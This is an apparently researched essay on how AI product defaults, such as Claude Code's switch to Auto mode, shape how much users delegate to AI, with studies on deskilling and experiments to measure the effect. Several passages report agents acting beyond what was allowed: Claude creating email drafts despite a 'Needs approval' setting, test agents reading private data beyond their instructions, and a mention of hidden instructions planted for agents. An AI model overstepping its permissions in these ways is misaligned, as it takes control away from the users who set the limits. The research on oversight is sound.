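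## Usage records from deployed AI agents

Until somebody runs that experiment, much of the evidence about everyday delegation will come from companies' records of their own products. One well-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before most of these actions unless the user had changed the settings.

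### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

Interruptions became more common too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 percent of turns (a turn is the work Claude does in response to one message), and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic thinks this is because new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If users had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

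But a rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that people stop Claude more often, because users who approve each action can also stop it by refusing. For example, a user who gets five requests per turn and refuses 3 percent of them would refuse at least one request in about 14 percent of turns. If she switches to automatic approval, these refusals disappear, so her interruptions could rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns while she stops Claude less often overall.

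Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than supervision. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of them, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

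In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. A model trained only on permission requests might therefore forecast that users want to delegate almost everything, although many still want to decide what Claude works on.

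A user who rejects a plan may just want a better one. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reader would approve most requests. In March, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent. The reported refusal rate later fell from about 7 in 100 requests to 3 in 100. People may have stopped reading the requests, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently.

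By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let Claude run at least some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. For nearly all of them, the rule allowed every command or was broad enough to have much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

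These rules are better evidence of what people want than approvals are, because users have to write them deliberately. They show that many users already wanted fewer requests before Anthropic changed the default. But the old default may have helped create that desire by interrupting people so often. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted automatic review because fatigue with permission requests was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

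### The change of default

Automatic review, which Anthropic calls Auto mode, began as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a research preview that users had to turn on themselves. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, as Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that day. What happened to each user depended on their plan and earlier settings:

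| User's situation | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| On one of these plans, with no default of their own | Showed a notice and started new sessions in Auto mode |
| Had set a different default | In some cases, asked once whether they wanted to switch |
| Had a pinned default, or a Team administrator had set one | Changed nothing |
| On an Enterprise plan, or using Claude through the API or a cloud provider | Left Auto mode optional for the time being |

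The differences between plans soon shrank. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in Auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That version was out by September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On October 22, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations. Claude Code users can still change modes at any time.

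### Did the default follow behaviour?

One reading of these events is that Anthropic saw people delegating, set a default to match, and will now see more delegation because of the default. The first part fits the record fairly well, since Anthropic cites both the approval rate and users' own rules to explain the change. But it also cites safety tests and the advantages of letting Claude work longer without stopping. The new default also doesn't simply copy what users were doing, since switching to Auto mode meant more review for someone who had been bypassing every check.

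The default also depended on the plan, not on a forecast about each user. Pro users who had not set their own default all got the same one, whether they read every request and refused many or approved everything without looking. Enterprise plans kept manual approval as the default for the time being. The case therefore does not test personalized defaults, although a shared default can also change the behaviour that the company later learns from.

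The second part of the reading is plausible but untested. In the experiments on defaults, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its old default pushed new users towards approving each action, and that this may explain some of the change in their behaviour as they gained experience. If the old default influenced people's behaviour, the new one probably will too. The usage figures Anthropic gave when announcing the new default all come from before it took effect, so they can't show how large its effect is.

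Later figures will be hard to compare with these. The share of users with their own shell rules was already growing by about one percentage point a week, so a ten-point rise in automatic approval over the next ten weeks might have happened anyway. The approval rate will also measure something different, because most actions under Auto mode no longer lead to a request. Someone who never opens the settings will count as a user of Auto mode, just as the email user's silence counts as approval.

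The staggered introduction partly solves this problem, because Pro users had the new default for some weeks before Enterprise users did. If automatic approval rose by 30 points among Pro users during that time and 5 among Enterprise users, the default might explain the 25-point difference. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because many Enterprise users work under security rules set by an administrator. The company could avoid relying on this assumption by randomly choosing some users to keep the old default, known as a holdout group.

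### The safety case

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that automatic review prevents more harm than the average user does. In May and June 2026, it examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from account holders who had agreed to share their data. A model rated the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

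Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review involved harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested. Automatic review also did better in the study of 1,053 testers described earlier. These results are a serious reason to change the default, even if the change also leads people to delegate more.

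The percentages describe only flagged sessions, however. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of each kind, and 6 of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions will be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though both kinds are equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, and the comparison could also be biased in the other direction. Automatic sessions may run longer and give Claude more chances to do damage, which would make a lower rate per session more impressive.

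The people in the comparison had also chosen between Auto mode and manual approval themselves, since Auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more situations where a mistake would do serious damage.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that Auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But he points out that Auto mode missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he worries more about attackers hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. The safety results also don't show whether users will come to want more delegation or lose the ability to do the work themselves, and a safer default could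 lead to both.

### Several causes for the same rise

Better models are one possible cause of the rise in automatic approval from 20 to over 40 percent, since Claude may have improved between a user's first session and her 750th. Anthropic points out that Claude's longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when a new model came out. This suggests that better models aren't the whole explanation. But these were the longest 0.1 percent of turns, and the median stayed around 45 seconds. Users may also take weeks to discover what a new model can do, in which case a sudden improvement would change their behaviour gradually.

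People could also have learned when to trust Claude. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because Claude had improved, because they had learned to give it better instructions, or both.

Heavy users may have been different from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Of 100 new users, 20 might always approve automatically and 80 never do so. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 to 40 percent without anybody changing their behaviour. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding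 that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of Auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), because more productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt it.

The work people gave Claude also changed. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent over seven months, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27 percent. A user might delegate more because she now uses Claude for other kinds of work, while still wanting as much control over any given task as before.

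Fatigue is hard to distinguish from a change in what a user wants. A user who is tired of requests may turn on automatic approval to stop them, though she might still prefer to decide about important actions if Claude asked only about those. A user who no longer cares about such decisions would choose the same setting. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to offer both the option of being asked only about important actions, or at least ask what they want.

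Greater delegation also doesn't mean that users have become less skilled. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, each message from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Users who showed at least intermediate knowledge reached verified success in 28 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices. Huang and Vishnoi's basic model predicts that more skilled people delegate less. A version in which the AI's performance depends partly on the user's skill has weaker feedback and fits these results better.

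Anthropic used a model to estimate each user's expertise from the conversation and didn't test what anyone could do without Claude. It also couldn't see whether people went on to use the code, so the records don't show whether delegating more made them better off.

### Endoscopists working without AI

Hospital records can sometimes show how well people work without AI, because doctors may use it on only some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that in late 2021 introduced a system for spotting bowel growths. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

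Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained when they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

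The two periods differed in other ways, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier three months had been unusually good by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

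Lost skill is also a less certain explanation because doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, below the original unaided rate of 28.4 percent. If patients had been similar and only the doctors' unaided performance had declined, the AI-assisted rate should have been at least as high as the old unaided one. Either the patients had fewer adenomas, in ways the adjustments missed, or the doctors had become less attentive even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused, which could happen without any loss of skill.

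A later trial in Norway tested what happens when AI goes away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more:

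| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days. A temporary decline would fit either inattention or skill that returns with practice, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a lasting fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

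Neither study measured what the doctors wanted. In Poland, whether a doctor had AI depended on the date, so a fall in detection could not lead anyone to delegate more. An office worker who noticed a similar decline in her own work could respond by delegating more of it to AI.

### Developers who would not work without AI

A study designed to measure how much AI speeds up programmers' work also gives some evidence about what people want. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced developers take 19 percent longer to complete their tasks. That August, it began a larger experiment with 57 developers. They submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

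METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

In the raw estimates, developers from the first study worked 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits worked 4 percent faster, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are likely to be those that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

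The developers' reluctance doesn't show that AI had changed their tastes or eroded their skills. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20 hours, which is a good reason to want AI even if his skills haven't declined. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after becoming "more used to taking an Uber". That sounds more like a habit, but it also fits a preference for the faster option.

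Some developers showed signs of dependence, in the sense that they organised their work around AI help, even without a forecast or default to prompt them. Some had begun to choose different kinds of tasks that suited AI, and some worked on something else while an agent was busy.

METR's difficulty would also affect attempts to measure dependence directly. If a company asked volunteers to give up automatic replies for a month, the users who depended on them most might refuse, and those who agreed might save their hardest messages for later. The company would then underestimate how dependent its users had become.

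## Measuring and limiting the effect in a live product

METR depended on developers who were willing to do half their tasks without AI. A company that runs an assistant can learn about its own influence more easily, because it can randomly assign users different defaults and compare what they later choose.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can move its users. An investigator lists the changes the company could make to its system at a given moment. For each change, the investigator works out how far each user's behaviour would move and averages this over all users. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

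P = the largest value, over all possible changes f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what she would do after change f, and dist is the distance between the two. For the email assistant, z could be the share of routine messages a user delegates, and f could be a new default. If that default raised half the users' shares by 10 percentage points and lowered the other half's by 10, the company's power would be at least 10 points, even though the average share stayed the same.

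Testing a single change gives a lower bound on the company's power, even though nobody can test every possible change. If automatic replies raise delegation by 17 points on average, the company's power is at least 17 points. The investigator can establish this without knowing why users respond or what the company wants.

Hardt and colleagues also study a simplified market in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm. The firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, which suggests that personalized defaults give a company more influence than one default for everybody. The firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than people's alternatives. The email user could write her own replies instead, but if she gets worse at writing, that alternative loses value and the company may be able to influence her more.

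### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a lower bound on this kind of power for search engines. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used Google and Bing as usual with a browser extension installed. The extension randomly left each results page alone or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. It made any changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared.

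People clicked Google's top result 43 percent of the time when it was in its usual place, and 24 percent when the extension moved it to second place. Moving it to third place lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. If clicks depended only on stable preferences, the order would have made no difference.

The researchers needed no access to Google's systems, so outsiders could perhaps study a browser-based assistant the same way. They recruited participants through personal contact and email, so the exact figures may not apply to everybody.

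The extension randomized each search separately, which works only if rearranging one page doesn't affect what people do on the next. A company testing a delegation default wants to measure its effect on later choices, so it has to randomize users instead of messages and keep each user on the same default for weeks.

While two groups of users have different defaults, a difference in how much they delegate could reflect either the current setting or a lasting change in what they want. Google's advertising researchers had the same problem when they studied whether seeing poor ads makes people less inclined to click on ads later. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they showed two groups different ads, often for about three months, and then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference came from what people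 had seen earlier. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

Short tests can overstate a lasting effect or miss it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment, with about 300,000 users in each group, that changed what people saw when they first opened an updated application. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third. In a one-week test, the drop would have looked lasting. A test that short would also miss an effect that builds slowly, such as the loss of a skill.

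### A randomized test for delegation

To test a delegation default, the company first forecasts how much each user wants to delegate and saves the forecasts, so that later behaviour can't alter them. Among users with the same forecast, it randomly assigns each one a default that matches the forecast, a random default, or no default, in which case the user must choose a setting. After eight weeks, everyone must choose a setting, so inertia can't explain the final settings. The company then records what users delegate over the next four weeks.

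Suppose the model forecasts that a set of users will delegate 62 percent of their tasks, which is high enough for the company to turn on automatic replies. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Setting during the first eight weeks | Tasks delegated in the last four weeks |
|---|---|
| Automatic replies, because of the forecast | 62% |
| Automatic replies, by chance | 60% |
| Asking first, by chance | 41% |
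| The user's own choice | 45% |

Users whose default was set from the forecast delegated 62 percent, exactly as predicted. Users with the same forecast who chose for themselves delegated 45 percent, so the default had a lasting effect of 17 percentage points. Without the active-choice group, the company would have missed this effect and thought its model was simply accurate.

Users who got automatic replies by chance delegated almost as much as those who got them because of the forecast. The default therefore caused most of the effect, and telling users that the company had chosen it for them added little. Users whose assistant asked first ended up 4 points below those who made their own choice, so asking first isn't neutral either. The company should run the same test on users with low forecasts. If automatic replies also raise their later delegation, the default is creating demand among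 people the model predicted would refuse.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* calls for longitudinal evidence on whether people keep the same limits on AI after seeing it succeed and fail, which this test would also provide. The active-choice group would give the company a baseline from real users for the penalized objective. Carroll and colleagues had to estimate that baseline by simulation.

The company has to count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who leave. Simionato (2026) warns in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* that engagement metrics can miss a change's effect on whether users stay. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, of whom 450 would choose automatic replies whatever default they had. If 150 of the others in the group with automatic replies on by default dislike them so much that they cancel, 450 of the remaining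 850 will choose them, or 53 percent. The default would appear to have raised demand by 8 points, but only because people who didn't want automatic replies had left.

To keep a random default from doing harm, the company should tell users about the test, limit it to low-stakes messages, and hold each message for an hour so that users can cancel it. Because the test leaves out important letters, its results may not apply to them.

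### How many users the test needs

Suppose the company wants to compare the share of users who choose automatic replies at the end, which is a yes-or-no choice. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, at the usual 5 percent significance level. For this, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, a rule that Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, also use. If the true shares are 45 and 50 percent and each group has n users, the requirement is

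2.8 × √[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50)/n] = 0.05

which gives an n of about 1,560. A difference of 17 points would need only about 130 users per group. A user who handles 100 messages still counts as one user here, since one person's decisions are closely related. If colleagues share clients or an inbox, the company would have to assign whole teams to the same default, and would need more people.

### Explaining the 17 points

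Follow-up tests can help show why the default had a lasting effect. The company would run each test on a random half of the users in both the forecast-default group and the active-choice group, and see whether the gap between the groups changes.

To check whether users are losing skill, the company has them write the same few messages without AI at the start and end of the study. It records how long they take, and raters who don't know which group each user is in score the messages. If the forecast-default group has become slower or worse compared with the active-choice group, some deskilling has occurred. This doesn't yet show that users delegate because they have lost skill.

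In a practice period, users write their own replies for two weeks and then choose a setting again. If delegation falls from 62 to 57 percent in the forecast-default group and stays at 45 percent in the other, lost skill may explain up to 5 points of the original 17-point gap. Practice also interrupts habits, so if delegation drops but users do no better on the test tasks, that would point to habit instead.

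To put a dollar value on switching back, the email company could adapt a method that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used with 53,166 Facebook users. They offered each person a random amount, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a small random share of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The company could make similar offers for a month without automatic replies. Suppose the median user wants $12 in the forecast-default group and $5 in the active-choice group. The forecast default would then have added $7 to the payment the median user wants for going back, whatever the reason.

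To isolate dependence, the company could ask some users about stopping tomorrow and others about stopping in two months. If the extra cost falls from $7 to $2 with two months' notice, most of the $7 came from arrangements that people could change, such as clients who expect an answer within minutes. The extra cost is in dollars, so the company can't subtract it from the 17 points.

The company could show active-choice users accurate figures on how often people had to correct the assistant's replies, and why. If their delegation then rises from 45 to 50 percent, about 5 points of the gap probably reflect learning. This may underestimate learning, because reading statistics teaches users less than eight weeks of experience does.

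In an unhurried review, users read ten of their recent messages, decide whether they would have wanted to see each one before the assistant replied, and then choose a setting. If this narrows the gap by 3 points, those users had probably been delegating out of habit.

With these numbers, practice, information and review account for 13 points, and dependence or a new taste may explain the other 4. The separate effects don't have to add up to the total, because either practice or a review might change the same person's mind. Each follow-up also needs a large sample because it compares two differences. Detecting a 5-point change in a yes-or-no choice takes about 3,100 users in each of four groups.

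### Remedies and what they cost

A company could make part of the test permanent by keeping a small random holdout group on active choice. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than users without them, but the two groups placed about the same value on it. A company that looked only at time spent might conclude that ads made Facebook less valuable to users, and it could make the same mistake with usage figures for delegation.

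Users in the holdout group may miss a helpful or safer default, and the company has to keep the old version working. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, reports that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them mainly when people may use a feature differently over time, as they may with delegation. Small companies may not have enough users. A company needs about 780 people in the holdout group to detect a 5-point difference, even when it compares them with all its other users, and a 0.5 percent holdout from 100,000 users contains only 500.

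Requiring an active choice takes little of users' time, but when they sign up, they don't yet know how good the assistant is. If the company asks again after two months, they will know more, but they may also have started to depend on the assistant. Asking both times is better than asking once, because the first answer shows what users wanted before the default could affect them.

Permissions could also expire. Automatic replies might turn off after 90 days unless the user renews them, so her silence would no longer count as approval. But they could turn off while she is on holiday, leaving clients without an answer. And if renewing takes one click, she may do it without thinking, and the company will learn little from it.

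Users also need to be able to withdraw a permission at any time. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting individual users set an AI agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most did better on this point. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they couldn't withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones in the app's history still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only remedies were the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the browser it controlled.

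In the chat version of Claude, Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval," but Claude sometimes created one without asking. The setting therefore didn't reliably control Claude's behavior, and a study that relied on settings would wrongly count such a user as someone who approves every draft.

Making delegation easy to revoke helps only users who think of revoking it. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the estimated switching cost was negligible, yet 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive. A more prominent "off" button would do little for such users, but requiring an active choice would reach them. Turning off automatic replies also doesn't restore a user's writing skill if she has lost it.

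Regular unaided practice can counter the loss of skill. For example, the assistant could leave one routine reply in ten for the user to write. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly people forget. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with a fixed delegated share, a user who keeps a tenth of the work ends up with a skill of 0.05 if the strength of forgetting, Δ, is 2, and 0.53 if it is 0.1. Practice also uses some of the time the assistant saves, so it should be optional. Someone who wants to stay good at writing difficult letters would do better to practise those than routine replies.

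### Rules written by users

Users could decide in advance what an assistant may do, before its behaviour has had much chance to influence them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two other designs. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its instructions required, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

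People in one group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. People in the last group wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
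|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excess actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

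Most of the rules left the decision for later. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The approval rate was high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But this selection can't explain the whole result, since 60 percent of all excess actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40 and 46 percent in the others.

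People sometimes want an action that goes beyond the agent's instructions. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84 percent of people approved under every design. The agent didn't use any real accounts, so people had little reason to be careful. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment. The results were similar without them, but that left only 16 people in the group.

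Yan suggests that an assistant could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular client. This would save time and give people rules specific enough to decide individual cases. But the proposed rule would also be a forecast from past approvals, with the same risk that approvals given without attention become a standing permission. Asking the user to confirm the rule reduces that risk only if she reads it.

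### The cost of asking more questions

Several of these remedies involve asking users more questions, which may make them answer more carelessly. This is a serious objection to having users approve each action, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command after many earlier requests. It applies much less to occasional questions about the default. A user who approves 100 routine replies a month answers 1,200 questions a year, while one who chooses her default every three months answers four.

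Asking less often doesn't guarantee careful answers, though. The people who wrote rules in Yan's study saw about 40 percent fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, but they approved a larger share of the excess requests. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already dealt with the danger, but the study didn't test this.

A company can estimate how many users answer carelessly by randomly changing the order of the options. Suppose 52 percent of users choose automatic replies when that option comes first and 42 percent when it comes second. If careless users simply click the first option and everyone else ignores the order, 10 percent of users are careless. Among the other 90 percent, the share who want automatic replies is 42/90, or about 47 percent. The company is asking too often if the careless share grows each time it asks.
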